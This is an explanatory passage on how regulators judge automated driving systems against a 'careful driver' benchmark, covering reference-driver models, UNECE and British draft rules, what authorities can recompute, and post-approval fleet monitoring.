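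A safety case is a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its ADS handles motorway cut-ins at least as well as a competent and careful driver. It argues that model 1 with a delay of 1.25 seconds represents such a driver, that 10,000 simulated cut-ins cover the cut-ins the ADS will meet on the road, and that the ADS avoided every crash the modelled driver avoided. Its evidence is measured reaction times, traffic recordings, simulation logs, and track tests of the simulator.

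The ADS described earlier, which brakes late but hard, passes the usual cut-in against the chosen driver but fails it against a driver with the annex's delay of 1.15 seconds. An authority could rerun all 10,000 cut-ins and reproduce the manufacturer's results exactly, but the verdict would still depend on a 0.1-second difference in reaction time. The authority therefore has to judge whether the measurements support the choice of driver.

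The new rules also require audits of the company's safety management, meaning its processes for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. An audit can establish that engineers investigate every simulated crash and fix the causes. This gives the authority a reason to trust evidence it cannot reproduce, but does not show that the ADS drives as well as a careful driver.

### Choosing how to represent the careful driver

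A guidance document will accompany both rules. Its draft text on the careful driver, paragraph 3.2.3(b), developed from a British proposal of May 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft lets manufacturers use a reference driver, a description of careful behaviour, or both, with no presumption that one approach is better than another. Manufacturers have to explain their choice and allow for national differences. If they use data on human drivers, they have to select and interpret it appropriately.

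Under the behaviour-based approach, a manufacturer could list what careful drivers do, such as keeping two seconds behind the car ahead and slowing beside a parked lorry, and then show that its ADS does the same. An inspector can check much of this on one trace, as with a safety envelope. But an ADS can do everything on the list and still brake 1.5 seconds after a car starts to cut in, and so have a crash that model 1 would have avoided. The list therefore needs a requirement about reaction time, which raises the dispute over the reference driver's settings again.

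Because the guidance favours neither approach, an authority could not reject a safety case just because it lacks a reference driver. It would have to find fault with the manufacturer's explanation. This freedom helps with conflicts that no existing driver model covers, such as the lorry wheel bouncing across two lanes. But for cut-ins, it lets a manufacturer try several comparators and present the one that its ADS beats. An authority can guard against this by asking which other comparators the manufacturer tried.

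The guidance is not final, and its wording on the careful driver may change before WP.29 votes. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the responsible working party sent it to WP.29 for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists a version dated 13 November among the papers for the November session.

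### Described behaviours in Britain

The British government also prefers to judge vehicles by their behaviour. Its consultation *Automated vehicles* proposes ten principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself, such as obeying traffic law, staying in control, behaving predictably and responding to hazards "proactively". The government rejects a numerical target for now because British fleets are too small to produce significant results, a fair benchmark is hard to set, and crash statistics become available only after a vehicle has been authorised.

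The government reasons that if automated vehicles show the behaviours of careful and competent drivers, they will collectively match those drivers' level of safety. The behaviours don't guarantee this, as the example of the ADS that starts braking after 1.5 seconds shows. Requiring them can also be stricter than requiring a vehicle to match a reference driver. Model 1, the careful driver of Regulation 157, never slows in anticipation, so it would arguably fail the principle on hazards.

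Two other principles affect the comparison. One is to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is similar to the group rule but weaker, because a small increase for motorcyclists might count as proportionate. Under the other, any comparison with human drivers should use data sufficiently representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A manufacturer that relied on model 1 would have to show that values from Japanese experiments apply to those drivers.

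People already judge careful driving by watching it, and the consultation describes two attempts to judge automated vehicles the same way. British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard for lane-keeping systems based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for examiners. Such a driver is easier to find and observe than an average careful one. But an examiner will rarely see a dangerous cut-in on an ordinary drive, so the emergency response still has to be tested in simulation or on a test track.

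### What an authority can recompute

| Rule | What an authority can recompute | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, Annex 3 | Whether either model avoids a given crash | Whether the models represent a careful driver, and any conflict they don't cover |
| EU rule, cut-in formula | Whether the time to collision was above the limit, from one recording | Any departure from the set parameters |
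| EU rule, remaining risk | The risk estimate, given the scenarios and their weights | The target, the weights and the missing scenarios |
| Regulation 185 | Any simulation whose programs and inputs it has | The choice of comparator, the coverage and the credibility of the simulator |
| British draft principles | Measurable parts, such as speed and following distance | Whether the rest of the driving was careful |

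Recomputing a comparison also requires the ADS to behave the same way when the authority runs it again. A Japanese paper from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists poor reproducibility and the difficulty of tracing the cause of an accident among its concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. If such a system crashes in some runs of a cut-in and not in others, the authority needs many runs to estimate how often it crashes.

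If one authority accepts a weak reference driver, the vehicle can be sold wherever Regulation 185 applies, because approvals are mutually recognised. In September 2026 the UN working party set up workshops where authorities and manufacturers can compare how they apply the new rules, and the first took place in October.

China's industry ministry has drafted a mandatory national standard that adds uniform test scenarios to the global rule's methods, according to 刘 (2026), *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*. Uniform scenarios let an authority compare manufacturers directly and repeat their tests. But manufacturers can tune their software to the scenarios, as with any fixed test set.

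Monitoring after approval provides another check on the manufacturer's argument. At an October meeting of the UN group that drafted the rules, the European Commission presented research on warning signs that a fleet can report before it has many crashes. The research used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the American SHRP2 recordings. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures come from the vehicle's own recorded data, so they can show that a fleet drives closer to danger than its safety case predicted, but they can't show whether a careful driver would have done better.

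For that comparison, an authority needs the manufacturer's reference driver as a program it can run, along with the scenarios and the ADS's logs. The EU's application form already calls for the choice of scenarios, the tools, the results and their uncertainty, and a simulation handbook. If an authority also had the program, it could change the reference driver's delay from 1.25 to 1.15 seconds and, for a driver as simple as model 1, rerun all 10,000 cut-ins in under two minutes.
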